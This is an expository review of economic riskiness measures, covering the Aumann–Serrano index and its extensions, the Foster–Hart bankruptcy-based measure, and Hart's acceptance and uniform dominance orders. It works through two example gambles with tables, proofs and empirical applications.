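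The index, which requires a positive average, is also sensitive to small changes in that average when it is near zero. Lowering both of A's outcomes by 0.5 halves its average and raises its index from 7.7 to 15.8. An index calculated from past returns can therefore be badly wrong if the estimated average is slightly wrong.

Another difficulty arises when losses have no upper limit. Li's example is a contract to sell an asset later at a fixed price, when the asset's future price is log-normally distributed. The average of e^(−αg) is then infinite for every positive α, so every exponential agent refuses the contract, and Li sets its riskiness to infinity.

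*Investment under Duality Risk Measure* (Xu, 2014) describes a gamble for which the average of e^(−αg) does not equal 1 at any positive α. The gamble loses n with probability e^(−3n−3)/n², for every whole number n from 1 upwards, and otherwise gains 3. The average is below 1 for every positive α up to 3 and infinite for every larger α.

Li's rule would also make this gamble infinitely risky, which would break duality. The exponential agent with α = 3 accepts the gamble, so duality would require the less risk-averse agent with α = 1 to accept any less risky gamble. A is less risky, but that agent refuses it.

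Xu instead defines the index as the reciprocal of the largest α at which the average does not exceed 1. This definition gives Xu's gamble an index of 1/3, agrees with the original wherever the equation has a solution, and preserves both axioms. Xu proves that no other nontrivial index on all random outcomes satisfies both. Schulze (2014), in *Existence and computation of the Aumann–Serrano index of riskiness and its extension*, also proves that an extension satisfying duality is unique.

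### Relative riskiness

Investors usually think of a risky asset as multiplying their money rather than adding a fixed amount to it. Schreiber rewrites the theory for this case. A security turns wealth w into w × r, where r is random, and its index S solves

average of r^(−1/S) = 1

Relative risk aversion is absolute risk aversion multiplied by wealth. An agent with constant relative risk aversion makes the same decision about a security at every level of wealth, just as an exponential agent does about a gamble. The agent who is indifferent to the security has a relative risk aversion of 1 + 1/S. The duality axiom now uses relative instead of absolute risk aversion, and the scaling axiom now requires that investing in perfectly correlated copies of a security twice in a row be twice as risky as investing once. Schreiber proves that S is the only index satisfying both axioms, again up to a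 multiple. S equals the Aumann–Serrano index of the logarithm of r.

Any gamble taken at a known level of wealth is also a security. For someone with wealth of 15, A leads to a final wealth of 12 or 20, a return of 0.8 or 1.33. The table shows S for the two gambles at three levels of wealth.

| Wealth | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 1 | 0.34 |
| B | 2.3 | 1 | 0.38 |

A is relatively riskier for someone with wealth of 10, because its loss of 3 is 30% of their wealth. The two gambles tie at a wealth of 15, and B is relatively riskier at 30. As the gambles become small compared with wealth, the ranking by S approaches the ranking by R.

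Schreiber also gives an example in which the two indices rank two investments differently, both starting from a wealth of 100. The first gives a final wealth of 90 or 120 with equal chances, and the second gives 75 with probability 1/4 or 135 with probability 3/4. The first has the higher R (20.8 against 20.1), while the second has a slightly higher S (0.257 against 0.256).

Schreiber argues that we should expect two orders of riskiness, since Arrow and Pratt defined two kinds of risk aversion, but concedes that it may not be clear which order fits better. This weakens the claim that duality singles out one index, because duality does so only after we decide whether a risk is an amount added to wealth or a proportion of it. For A and B, that decision can reverse the ranking.

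### Judging investments by the index

Kadan and Liu (2014), in *Performance evaluation with high moments and disaster risk*, use the reciprocal of the index to score investments, so that a higher number is better and, unlike with the Sharpe ratio, the score accounts for rare disasters. The index rises with the even-numbered moments of a gamble's outcomes, such as the average fourth power, which is large when extreme results are possible. It falls with the odd-numbered moments, such as the average third power, which is low when the extreme results are losses. For normally distributed returns, higher moments add no information beyond the mean and variance, and a related measure that Homm and Pigorsch (2012) propose in *Beyond the Sharpe ratio* is equivalent to the Sharpe ratio.

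Otherwise, the difference can be large. Adding a 0.1% chance of losing 100 to Gamble A lowers its Sharpe ratio from 0.25 to 0.18 and raises its index from 7.7 to about 31, which cuts its score to about a quarter. Hodoshima and Yamawake (2021), in *Sensitivity of Performance Indexes to Disaster Risk*, added a loss of 15 with probability 0.001 to a set of small gambles. The score fell by more than half, while the Sharpe ratio barely changed.

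Kadan and Liu applied the score to well-known investment strategies, mostly with monthly data from January 1962 to December 2009. One was momentum, buying assets that have recently done well and selling those that have done badly. According to Szudejko (2014), in *Performance Evaluation with High Moments and Disaster Risk (Digest Summary)*, momentum no longer beat buying and holding once the score accounted for higher moments. Private equity lost its advantage over public shares, and actively managed mutual funds did no better than passive ones after fees.

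These results show that the index can overturn rankings based on mean and variance in real data. But a score based on past returns includes only the disasters that happened during the period, so even 48 years of monthly data may make a strategy look safer than it is if its worst month is still to come.

Using the index to choose a portfolio is harder to justify than using it to compare past results. Chew and Sagi (2022), in *A critical look at the Aumann-Serrano and Foster-Hart measures of riskiness*, show that ranking investments by their mean and riskiness violates expected utility. The portfolios chosen this way are generally not the best ones for the class of expected-utility agents that Hart uses to justify the index.

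## The Foster–Hart measure: the wealth needed to take a gamble safely

The Aumann–Serrano index gives Gamble A the same number whether the person considering it has 4 or 4 million, although a loss of 3 would almost ruin the first person. In *An Operational Measure of Riskiness*, Foster and Hart (2009) instead measure a gamble by the level of wealth below which accepting it is risky. This level depends only on the gamble, so it can serve as a risk index, which each person compares with their own wealth.

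This needs a definition of "risky" that doesn't rely on anyone's preferences. Foster and Hart use the danger of going bankrupt.

### A rule for avoiding bankruptcy

In Foster and Hart's model, an agent starts with some wealth, cannot borrow, and faces one gamble in each period. The agent knows the outcomes and probabilities of the current gamble but not which gambles will come later, and the sequence may be as unfavourable as an opponent could make it.

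The agent follows a rule that gives every gamble g a critical wealth Q(g). They reject g if their current wealth is below Q(g) and accept it otherwise. Critical wealth scales with the stakes, so doubling a gamble doubles its critical wealth. The agent goes bankrupt if their wealth shrinks towards zero over time. A rule guarantees no bankruptcy if the probability of bankruptcy is zero for every starting wealth and every sequence of gambles.

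Foster and Hart prove that a rule gives this guarantee if and only if Q(g) ≥ R(g) for every gamble g, where R(g) is the one positive number that solves

average of log(1 + g/R(g)) = 0

This R(g) is the Foster–Hart measure.

The logarithm appears because gains and losses compound. Taking a gamble multiplies the agent's wealth by some factor. The table shows the factors for Gamble A at four levels of wealth.

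| Wealth | Factor after a gain | Factor after a loss | Factor after one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 7.5 | 1.67 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| 15 | 1.33 | 0.8 | 1.07 |

If an agent accepts A with a wealth of 5, they also accept A at double stakes with a wealth of 10 and at half stakes with a wealth of 2.5, because the rule scales. An opponent can keep offering the multiple of A that puts 60% of their wealth at risk. One gain and one loss together then reduce the agent's wealth by 20%, so 50 gains and 50 losses leave about 0.0014% of the original amount. The agent's expected wealth grows by 20% a round because a few lucky sequences pay enormous sums, but their actual wealth shrinks to zero with probability one.

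Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. If an agent accepts g only when their wealth is at least R(g), the expected change in log wealth is never negative. Bankruptcy would mean that log wealth falls without limit. A sum whose expected step is never negative can do this only if increasingly rare and large upward jumps balance an almost certain decline, and such jumps are impossible when gains are bounded.

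Riedel and Hellmann (2013) prove the result this way in *The Foster–Hart Measure of Riskiness for General Gambles*, without the original assumption that every gamble is a multiple of one of finitely many basic gambles.

The argument assumes only that the agent wants to avoid bankruptcy, not that the agent has a logarithmic utility function or any other. But the equation also gives the wealth at which an agent with logarithmic utility is indifferent to the gamble, which makes the measure easy to compare with expected utility.

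### Gambles A and B change places

For Gamble A, the equation says that the two factors multiply to 1:

(1 + 5/R) × (1 − 3/R) = 1

Multiplying out gives 2/R = 15/R², so R = 7.5. In general, an even chance of losing l or gaining m has a measure of l × m / (m − l), which is 600 for a bet that loses 100 or gains 120. For gamble B, solving (1 + 15/R) × (1 − 1/R)⁷ = 1 numerically gives R ≈ 6.2.

| Gamble | Foster–Hart | Aumann–Serrano |
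|---|---|---|
| A: lose 3 or gain 5 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| A′: A with the gain spread to 3 or 7 | 7.9 | 8.3 |
| B: lose 1 (7/8) or gain 15 (1/8) | 6.2 | 9.2 |
| Lose 100 or gain 120 | 600 | 602 |
| Decline the $100 car insurance | 20,040 | 7,491 |

B is now the less risky of the pair. Both measures rank A′ as riskier than A, as every risk-averse agent does. The two measures are almost equal for the even bet of 100 against 120, whose stakes are small compared with the wealth it requires.

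The Foster–Hart measure and the Aumann–Serrano index differ most on the gamble of declining rental car insurance. Someone with $10,000 has more wealth than the Aumann–Serrano index of that gamble, but could not cover the possible loss of $19,900.

### Riskiness as a wealth requirement

In 2013, Foster and Hart derived the same measure without mentioning bankruptcy, from four axioms for a wealth requirement. Three of the axioms are also used to derive the Aumann–Serrano index. The fourth, about taking one gamble after another, differs by accounting for winnings.

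Suppose a player with wealth Q(g) plays g and, after an outcome x, takes a second gamble that requires exactly their new wealth, Q(g) + x. The whole sequence then requires Q(g). For example, a player who starts with 7.5 and wins 5 on Gamble A has 12.5, which is just enough to play A again with stakes 5/3 as large. If the player stops after losing the first round, the compound gamble loses 3 with probability 1/2, breaks even with probability 1/4 and gains 13.33 with probability 1/4. Its measure is again 7.5.

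Foster and Hart defend the axioms as protection against manipulation. If halving a gamble cut its requirement by more than half, a firm could split a position in two and hold less capital against the same risk. If halving cut the requirement by less than half, two firms could save capital by merging their positions. And if worse outcomes didn't always raise the requirement, a firm could make its largest losses larger without holding more capital, as it can under value at risk.

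The axioms leave a family of measures, one for each γ of at least 1. Each measure gives the wealth at which an agent with constant relative risk aversion γ is indifferent between taking and refusing the gamble. The Foster–Hart measure is the case γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility. To see why every measure that satisfies the axioms belongs to this family, take any two gambles with a required wealth of 1. A player can repeat either one, always scaling it to current wealth, until their wealth is either very high or almost zero. Apart from small overshoots, the two compound gambles have the same two outcomes. Their probabilities must also match, because otherwise one would be plainly better than the other despite having the same required wealth. Only one value of γ fits those outcomes and probabilities, so γ is the same for every gamble.

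Values of γ below 1 fail because some gambles then have no critical wealth. For example, an agent with square-root utility (γ = 1/2) accepts an even chance of losing 1 or gaining 4 when their total wealth is only 1.

| γ | Requirement for A | Requirement for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 22.6 | 24.0 |

The wealth required for any gamble rises with γ, so the Foster–Hart measure is the least demanding in the family. As γ grows, the required wealth divided by γ approaches the Aumann–Serrano index, which Foster and Hart therefore describe as the maximal riskiness in the family.

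The case γ = 2 gives the wealth at which a gamble's stakes make money grow as fast as possible. Choosing stakes this way is called the Kelly criterion, after John Kelly's 1956 paper. Someone who follows it takes A at its stated stakes when their wealth is 15, twice A's Foster–Hart measure.

All the measures in the family satisfy the axioms and guarantee no bankruptcy, but they order A and B differently, so the axioms don't settle which is riskier. Foster and Hart's answer depends on choosing the smallest requirement, on the grounds that anything smaller would let some sequence of gambles ruin the agent.

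### How much the guarantee protects

The guarantee applies only in the limit, so an agent can still lose most of their wealth along the way. Suppose an agent with a wealth of 7.5 accepts A, and then in every round accepts the largest multiple of A that the rule allows. Each round multiplies their wealth by 5/3 or 3/5 with equal chances. Ten more losses than gains leave them with less than 1% of their initial wealth. This has a 32% chance of happening within the first 100 rounds, and over unlimited time it is certain. Their wealth always recovers eventually, so they never go bankrupt in Foster and Hart's sense, but few pension funds would accept losses this large.

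A stricter measure from the same family does limit such falls. If an agent accepts gambles only when they meet the requirement for some γ above 1, the average of their wealth raised to the power 1 − γ never increases. It follows that

probability of ever falling to a fraction f of starting wealth ≤ f^(γ − 1)

With γ = 2, the chance of ever falling to 1% of the starting wealth is at most 1%, and with γ = 3 it is at most 0.01%. With γ = 1 the bound is 100%, which gives no protection. This is a good reason to want more than the minimum, and someone who wants the protection of γ = 3 should treat B as riskier than A.

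The minimum can also be too strict for someone who will face only a few gambles. A person with a wealth of 7 who takes A once ends up with 4 or 12, so the gamble cannot bankrupt them. The measure rejects it only because a rule that accepts it, applied endlessly to gambles of every size, would eventually ruin them.

### The largest possible loss

The Foster–Hart measure always exceeds the gamble's largest possible loss. A smaller reserve could leave the agent with negative wealth, which has no logarithm. Every measure that satisfies the four axioms also exceeds the largest possible loss. Foster and Hart found this hard to prove, and earlier versions of their paper assumed it as an extra axiom.

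A very unlikely loss can therefore determine the Foster–Hart measure. If Gamble A also had a one-in-a-million chance of losing 100, its Aumann–Serrano index would rise from 7.7 to about 10, while its Foster–Hart measure would rise from 7.5 to just over 100. The Foster–Hart measure would still be just over 100 if the chance were one in a billion.

The defence is that an agent with wealth of 50 who accepts this gamble may lose more than they have, and that over an unlimited sequence even one-in-a-million losses occur. This reasoning is sensible for a bank that intends to exist indefinitely. It is less persuasive for someone who will take the gamble 300 times in their life, since their chance of ever suffering the large loss is 0.03%. Most people accept risks of that size without setting money aside to cover them.

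### Gambles with a continuous range of outcomes

Foster and Hart considered gambles with finitely many outcomes, whereas models in finance usually allow a continuous range. Riedel and Hellmann found that the defining equation can then have no solution, even in very simple cases. Their example is a gamble whose outcome g is uniformly distributed between −100 and 200, with an average gain of 50. The reserve R must be at least 100, the largest possible loss. At R = 100, the average of log(1 + g/R) is log 3 − 1, or about 0.099. The average is also positive at every larger reserve, so no finite R makes it zero.

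Riedel and Hellmann approximate the gamble by gambles with finitely many outcomes, and show that the measures of these gambles converge to the largest loss, 100. The table shows this for evenly spaced, equally likely outcomes from −100 to 200. If the measure were set to infinity instead, even a billionaire would have to refuse the gamble.

| Number of outcomes | Foster–Hart measure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 200 |
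| 4 | 128 |
| 7 | 111 |
| 31 | 100.4 |
| Continuous range | 100 |

With two outcomes, the agent loses 100 half the time. As the number of outcomes grows, a loss close to 100 becomes rare, and in the continuous case a loss of exactly 100 has probability zero. Riedel and Hellmann prove that the extended measure still guarantees no bankruptcy.

But the extension makes the measure less informative. For gambles spread evenly between −100 and some best outcome b, the equation has a solution only if b is below about 171.83. Above that, the measure is 100 whatever b is. A gamble spread evenly from −100 to 172 therefore has the same measure as one spread evenly from −100 to 10,000, although everyone who prefers more money to less would choose the second.

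The problem also arises in discrete models. The published version of *The Foster-Hart measure of riskiness for general gambles* (Hellmann and Riedel, 2015) adds that the measure is close to the maximal loss for many gambles with a large but finite number of outcomes.

Riedel and Hellmann also point out that the measure's ranking of investments can reverse as news arrives. Consider two investments, and suppose tomorrow's news is equally likely to be either of two kinds.

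| | After the first kind of news | After the second kind of news | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment 1 | Gamble A: 7.5 | 1% chance of playing A at ten times the stakes: 75 | 30.1 |
| Investment 2 | A at 0.9 times the stakes: 6.75 | A at nine times the stakes: 67.5 | 62.1 |

Investment 1 will be riskier by the Foster–Hart measure tomorrow whatever the news, yet today the measure is twice as high for Investment 2. This is because a 1% chance of playing a gamble has the same measure as playing it for certain, so tomorrow's measure, unlike today's, does not depend on how unlikely the large stakes are.

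### Using the measure on the stock market

An investor can usually choose how much of an asset to buy, so the measure is more useful as a fraction of wealth. Leiss and Nax (2015), in *Option-implied objective measures of market risk*, give the example of a share that costs $300 and will be worth $420 or $200 with equal chances. Buying one share is the bet that gains $120 or loses $100, which has a measure of $600, so an investor can safely put up to half of their wealth (300/600) into the share. An investor who always stays below this fraction avoids bankruptcy, and their wealth grows without limit.

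Nobody knows the probabilities of a real asset's returns, so Leiss and Nax inferred them from the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, between January 2003 and October 2013. Probabilities inferred this way overstate the chance of bad outcomes, because investors pay a premium for protection against them. The resulting safe fraction is therefore lower than the true one, and Leiss and Nax treat it as a cautious bound.

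They then checked whether a low safe fraction predicted that the index would fall before the options expired, usually within a few weeks. Of the 2,037 days in their data, 138 preceded a fall of more than 5% and 54 a fall of more than 10%. When the safe fraction was lower by 0.1, the odds of a 10% fall were about 30% higher. The fraction remained a significant predictor after they controlled for expected shortfall, the VIX (an index of expected volatility) and the TED spread (the gap between the interest rate on loans between banks and the rate on US Treasury bills). It was only weakly correlated with the usual measures, value at risk (0.20) and expected shortfall (0.26), which had a correlation of 0.98 with each other.

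This evidence is weaker than it first appears. On its own, the VIX predicted both sizes of fall better than the safe fraction did. The forecasts for all the days in a month run to the same expiry date, so the 54 days may represent only a handful of separate falls. Most of the large falls came in the 2008 financial crisis and the European debt crisis. Leiss and Nax's full model classified 94% of days correctly on days left out of the estimation, but never predicting a 5% fall would have been right on 93% of days.

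Other researchers use the measure to choose portfolios. Anand, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Foster-Hart optimal Portfolios*, report that a portfolio of Dow Jones shares chosen with it outperformed portfolios from several standard techniques after trading costs. However, the measure doesn't exist for a portfolio with a negative expected return. *Foster-Hart optimization for currency portfolios* argues that it therefore suits currencies better than shares, because currency traders routinely bet on falls as well as rises, which lets them keep their expected return positive.

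Forecasts of the measure are also hard to check against outcomes. A regulator can test a bank's 95% value at risk by checking whether losses exceeded it on about one day in twenty. According to *Cryptocurrency portfolio optimization with multivariate normal tempered stable processes and Foster-Hart risk* (2020), nobody has established such a test for the Foster–Hart measure. The guarantee is of little help in designing one, because it concerns what happens in the limit, and no finite record of gains and losses can contradict it.

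## Comparing gambles by who always rejects them

The Aumann–Serrano index ranks B as the riskier of our two gambles, while the Foster–Hart measure ranks A as riskier. The index is based on an axiom about more and less cautious agents, and the measure on a rule for avoiding bankruptcy. Hart derives both rankings from one idea, that a gamble is less risky when risk-averse agents reject it less. Like stochastic dominance, this approach takes all risk-averse agents into account, so it seems to complete the ranking they share without favouring any of them.

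### Acceptance dominance

Stochastic dominance compares two gambles by which one each agent prefers. Hart doubts that this preference matters when the agent would reject both. For example, the exponential agent with α = 1 prefers B to A but rejects both.

Hart therefore compares gambles by when agents reject them. Gamble g acceptance dominates gamble h if every risk-averse agent who rejects g at a given wealth also rejects h at that wealth. Equivalently, every risk-averse agent who accepts h at a given wealth also accepts g.

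This order keeps every comparison that stochastic dominance makes. If all risk-averse agents like g at least as much as h, then any of them who would reject g would also reject h.

It also adds comparisons, starting with a gamble and its own double, which stochastic dominance never ranks. For any change in wealth x, the level w + x lies halfway between w and w + 2x, so a concave utility function satisfies

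u(w + x) ≥ ½ u(w) + ½ u(w + 2x)

Averaging over A's outcomes shows that A's expected utility is at least the average of the expected utilities of doing nothing and taking the double. An agent who finds A no better than doing nothing must therefore also find the double no better than doing nothing. The same argument works for any gamble and any multiple above 1.

Acceptance dominance also gives a sensible ranking for the gamble C, which loses 0.1 or gains 2 with equal chances. Stochastic dominance could not rank C against A, but acceptance dominance ranks C as less risky, for a reason related to dilution.

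### Diluted gambles

Diluting a gamble means playing it with some probability and otherwise doing nothing. This never changes whether an agent accepts the gamble, but it can change whether stochastic dominance ranks it against another. Hart proves that g acceptance dominates h exactly when some dilution of g stochastically dominates some dilution of h, and one of the two can always be left undiluted.

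Suppose a coin toss decides whether we play the double of A. We then lose 6 with probability 1/4, gain 10 with probability 1/4, and otherwise break even. This gamble is a mean-preserving spread of A because it replaces the loss of 3 with an equal chance of −6 or 0, and the gain of 5 with an equal chance of 0 or 10. If we instead play A with probability 0.95, the average falls to 0.95, the same as C's, and C stochastically dominates the resulting gamble.

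One direction of Hart's theorem is immediate, because dilution doesn't affect acceptance. For the other direction, we can plot each agent as a point whose coordinates are the utility they would gain from g and from h. Acceptance dominance says that no agent lies in the region where g brings no gain and h brings a positive one. A weighted average of two risk-averse agents' utility functions is another risk-averse utility function, so the points form a convex set, and a straight line separates them from the forbidden region. The slope of that line is a single positive number λ for which

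gain from g ≥ λ × (gain from h)

for every agent. If λ is at most 1, the right-hand side is the gain from h diluted to probability λ, so g stochastically dominates the diluted gamble. If λ is above 1, we dilute g instead.

Gollier and Kimball (2017), in *New Methods in the Classical Economics of Uncertainty*, reach the same result in a more general setting. They ask when all risk-averse agents who prefer one gamble to a reference gamble must also prefer a second gamble to the reference, and call this a contingent comparison. Hart's order is the case in which the reference is doing nothing. In their insurance example, a manager wants to change a contract without losing customers, and the reference is going without insurance. The new contract has to suit only existing customers, who have shown something about their attitude to risk by buying the old one.

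They also show how to construct a gamble that anyone who dislikes a given gamble must dislike too. For example, the original might be an even chance of losing 2 or gaining 4. The new gamble is the original with probability 2/3 and otherwise an even chance of losing or gaining 1. Everyone who dislikes the original dislikes the new gamble, even though the original doesn't stochastically dominate it. Dominance fails because the original is more likely to lose 2.

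Checking a contingent comparison takes more work than checking stochastic dominance. For dominance, it is enough to check debtors, who care only about how much of a debt they can pay, but for a contingent comparison it is not. Let K be the compound gamble that plays A again after a gain, and so gives −3, 2 or 10 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. A debtor who is short by t accepts K only when t is above 4 and accepts A whenever t is above 3, so every debtor who accepts K also accepts A. But an agent with logarithmic utility and wealth of 7.4 accepts K, which they value the same as a sure wealth of 7.50, and refuses A, which they value the same as a sure wealth of 7.39.

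Gollier and Kimball show that we must also check agents whose utility is a mixture of two debtors' utilities, but no larger mixtures. Here, one such agent puts weight 0.45 on the utility of a debtor who has exactly enough to pay and weight 0.55 on that of a debtor who is short by 10. This agent's average gain is 0.15 from K and −0.125 from A.

*Comparative Statics for the Subjective* (2025) describes a further generalisation by Ashvinkumar, who considers two pairs of lotteries and asks when preferring the first lottery in one pair implies preferring the first in the other. One of the conditions for this implication is the debtor test. The paper also considers a related problem in which both the agent's utility and their beliefs about the probabilities are unknown.

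The scaling argument holds even then, because the inequality for concave functions applies to each outcome separately. If one toss decides both A and C, C pays at least 0.4 times what A pays whether the toss is won or lost. Anyone who accepts A therefore accepts C, whatever probability they assign to winning. The ranking of A above A′ can fail, because it depends on the spread being fair. An agent who thinks a gain of 7 is much more likely than a gain of 3 might accept A′ and refuse A.

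### Why acceptance dominance still leaves A and B unranked

The exponential agent with α = 0.12 accepts a gamble when the average of e^(−0.12g) is below 1. For the two gambles these averages are

A: (e^0.36 + e^(−0.6)) / 2 = (1.433 + 0.549) / 2 = 0.991

B: (7 × e^0.12 + e^(−1.8)) / 8 = (7 × 1.127 + 0.165) / 8 = 1.007

so this agent accepts A and rejects B.

The logarithmic agent with a wealth of 7 ends up with 4 or 12 after A. Since 4 × 12 = 48 is less than 7 × 7 = 49, they reject it. B leaves them with 6 in seven cases out of eight and 22 in the other. Multiplying the eight equally likely results gives 6⁷ × 22 = 6,158,592, which is more than 7⁸ = 5,764,801, so they accept B.

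These four decisions prove that no index can match every risk-averse agent's choices to accept or reject gambles. A difference in wealth does not explain the conflict, because the exponential agent makes the same decisions at every level of wealth, including 7.

Hart gives another such pair. The first gamble gains 20 or loses 10 with equal probability, and the second gains 50 with probability 2/3 or loses 20 with probability 1/3. An agent with logarithmic utility and wealth of 21 accepts only the first, while an agent with utility −1/x and wealth of 39 accepts only the second.

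A single refusal reveals little about an agent's utility function. When the logarithmic agent refuses A at a wealth of 7, we learn something about their utility between 4 and 12, but B could raise their wealth to 22. Hart's second step is therefore to compare gambles only by refusals that hold at every wealth level.

### Two kinds of sweeping rejection

An agent consists of a utility function and a level of wealth, so there are two natural ways to generalize a rejection. We can require an agent with a given utility function to reject the gamble at every level of wealth, or require agents with every utility function to reject it at a given level of wealth.

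- **Wealth-uniform dominance:** g ranks above h if every utility function that rejects g at all levels of wealth also rejects h at all levels of wealth.
- **Utility-uniform dominance:** g ranks above h if, at every level of wealth where all utility functions reject g, they all reject h too.

Hart applies both definitions to "regular" utility functions, for which absolute risk aversion does not rise with wealth and relative risk aversion does not fall. For each gamble, there must also be some level of wealth at which the agent rejects it. With these utility functions, both orders rank every pair of gambles. Wealth-uniform dominance gives the Aumann–Serrano ranking, and utility-uniform dominance gives the Foster–Hart ranking.

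| | Gamble A | Gamble B |
|---|---|---|
| Utility functions that reject it at all levels of wealth | absolute risk aversion never below 0.131 | absolute risk aversion never below 0.109 |
| Wealth at which all regular utility functions reject it | 7.5 or less | 6.2 or less |

More utility functions always reject B than always reject A, so B is riskier in the wealth-uniform order. But everyone rejects A over a wider range of wealth than B, so A is riskier in the utility-uniform order.

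The proof for the first row uses Aumann and Serrano's result that an agent rejects a gamble if their absolute risk aversion is at or above the gamble's cut-off (the reciprocal of its index) across all of its outcomes, and accepts it if their absolute risk aversion is below the cut-off across all of them. A regular agent's absolute risk aversion never rises as they get richer, so it approaches a lower limit. If that limit is at least 0.131, A's cut-off, the agent always rejects A. If it is lower, the agent's absolute risk aversion stays below 0.131 beyond some wealth, and they accept A once they are rich enough for all of its outcomes to lie in that range. Whether a regular agent always rejects a gamble therefore depends only on whether their limit is at least the gamble's cut-off, so any two gambles can be ranked by their cut-offs.

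The second row depends on the fact that a regular agent's relative risk aversion is never below 1. Suppose it were below 1 at some wealth. Since it doesn't fall as wealth rises, it would also be below 1 at every lower wealth. Utility would then approach a finite value as wealth approached zero, so losing almost everything would lower utility by only a limited amount. If a gamble's chance of loss were small enough, the agent would accept it at every wealth that could cover the loss, which the third condition rules out.

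Logarithmic utility has a relative risk aversion of exactly 1, so it is the least cautious regular function. Every regular agent rejects any gamble that a logarithmic agent with the same wealth rejects. At a given wealth, all regular agents therefore reject a gamble exactly when the logarithmic agent does, which is when that wealth is no greater than the gamble's Foster–Hart measure.

At a wealth of 7, every regular agent rejects A but the logarithmic agent accepts B, so A is riskier in the utility-uniform order. The wealth-uniform order gives the opposite ranking. The agent with α = 0.12 can't be used to show this, because a purely exponential agent accepts some gambles at every wealth and so isn't regular. But Hart's class includes a similar agent, whose utility is logarithmic up to a wealth of 1/0.12, or 8.33, and exponential beyond it. This agent never accepts B but accepts A whenever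 their wealth is above 11.33, so B is riskier in this order.

### What the rankings tell other agents

Most agents accept A at some wealth and B at some wealth. Hart shows that the wealth-uniform order has implications for these agents too. If g ranks above h, every regular agent who accepts h at some wealth will accept g at that wealth plus a fixed amount that depends only on the two gambles. This amount can be the largest loss of g plus the largest gain of h, which for A and B is 3 + 15 = 18.

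Suppose a regular agent rejects A at wealth w + 18. Then their absolute risk aversion must reach 0.131 at some wealth between w + 15 and w + 23. Because it doesn't rise with wealth, it is at least 0.131 at every wealth up to w + 15. That range covers every outcome of B for someone with wealth w, so the agent would reject B at w. Therefore, any regular agent who accepts B at wealth w accepts A at wealth w + 18. The logarithmic agent who accepts only B at a wealth of 7 needs just 0.5 more wealth to accept A.

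The guarantee does not hold in the other direction. The agent whose utility is exponential above 8.33 accepts A but rejects B however rich they become.

Hart regards this derivation of the Aumann–Serrano ranking as simpler than the one from the duality axiom, which involves two agents, two gambles and the index itself. By definition, the less risk-averse agent accepts whatever the more risk-averse one accepts, so the axiom adds content only where it compares two gambles for the same agent. Wealth-uniform dominance makes that comparison directly. Hart proves that it gives the same order as duality, and it needs no further axiom to produce a complete ranking.

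This order only ranks gambles, so we still need the scaling axiom to say that one gamble is twice as risky as another. The utility-uniform order also only ranks them, although the bankruptcy argument gives the Foster–Hart number an independent meaning.

### What the conditions on utility contribute

Kenneth Arrow proposed the first two conditions in the 1960s. The first is that an agent who accepts a gamble would still accept it if they were richer. The second is that an agent who rejects a gamble would still reject it if their wealth and the gamble were scaled up by the same factor. The wealth-uniform order needs only the first condition, and the utility-uniform order needs only the second and third.

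Without the first condition, an agent's caution can go up and down as they get richer. This happens, for example, when the value to them of each extra unit of money falls in steps.

| Wealth | 1,000–1,003 | 1,003–1,006 | 1,006–1,009 | 1,009–1,012 | 1,012–1,016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each extra unit | 100 | 70 | 43 | 31 | 18 |

Below a wealth of 1,000, each unit is worth twice as much as the one above it. The unit just above 1,016 is worth 1, and each later unit is worth a tenth of the one before. This utility function is increasing and concave, so the agent is risk-averse. At every level of wealth, the next five units are worth no more than the last three, so the agent never accepts A. But at a wealth of 1,001, B offers a seven-in-eight chance of losing a unit worth 100 and a one-in-eight chance of gaining fifteen units worth 704 altogether. Since 704 is more than 7 × 100,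 the agent accepts B.

If we admit this agent, A no longer ranks above B. B doesn't rank above A either, because of the agents with α near 0.12, so the wealth-uniform order is no longer complete. It still ranks A above the compound gamble K, which acceptance dominance does not. Any risk-averse agent who rejects A at every wealth also rejects K at every wealth, since K's second round only offers them another A. Hart's claim that without regularity the uniform comparisons become vacuous and go no further than acceptance dominance is therefore slightly too strong.

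Hart defends the first condition by asking how reasonable it would be to accept a gamble at a wealth of $1,000 and of $1,002 but reject it at $1,001. This seems a fair reason to ignore the agent in the table, whose behaviour depends on exactly where the steps fall.

The third condition is more contentious. Square-root utility violates it, as the even chance of losing 1 or gaining 4 showed. If we admit agents with this utility, we must also admit agents who are almost indifferent to risk, and they accept A at almost any wealth above 3 and B at almost any wealth above 1. The only wealth levels at which every agent rejects a gamble are then those no greater than its largest possible loss, so the utility-uniform order becomes a ranking by largest loss. A would still be riskier than B, but it would tie with A′ and with a gamble that has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 3.

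Hart argues that an agent who never rejects a particular gamble takes too many risks to be a good judge of how risky it is. Excluding such agents still leaves all those with a constant relative risk aversion of 1 or more, a range that Hart says appears consistent with observed behaviour.

That defence supports excluding very bold agents, but it does not show that the minimum should be exactly 1. With a higher minimum, the same proof would give the ranking of a stricter measure in Foster and Hart's family, so A and B would tie at a minimum of 2 and B would be riskier at 3. The utility-uniform order covers every regular agent, but only the boldest one affects the result, and the choice of class determines which agent that is. The best argument for 1 is that it is the lowest minimum that guarantees every gamble is sometimes rejected.

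A different objection applies to the wealth-uniform order, which depends on agents who stay cautious at any wealth. The agents who always reject B would reject it even as billionaires, although they can lose only 1. Agents with constant relative risk aversion will take any gamble once they are rich enough, so if the class contained only them, no agent would always reject any gamble, and all gambles would tie.

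The version with a fixed amount of extra wealth answers much of this objection, because it ranks A above B even among these agents. An agent with a relative risk aversion of 10 starts to accept A at a wealth of about 76 and B at about 88. This gap keeps growing as agents become more cautious, so no fixed amount of extra wealth is enough to make everyone who accepts A also accept B. An extra 18 is always enough to make everyone who accepts B also accept A.

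Under the order that ranks A as safer, the safer gamble is the one a regular agent will always accept with a little more money. Under the order that ranks B as safer, it is the one someone becomes willing to take first as wealth rises from zero. Hart gives no general reason to prefer either order, and asks when they agree, beyond cases of acceptance dominance.

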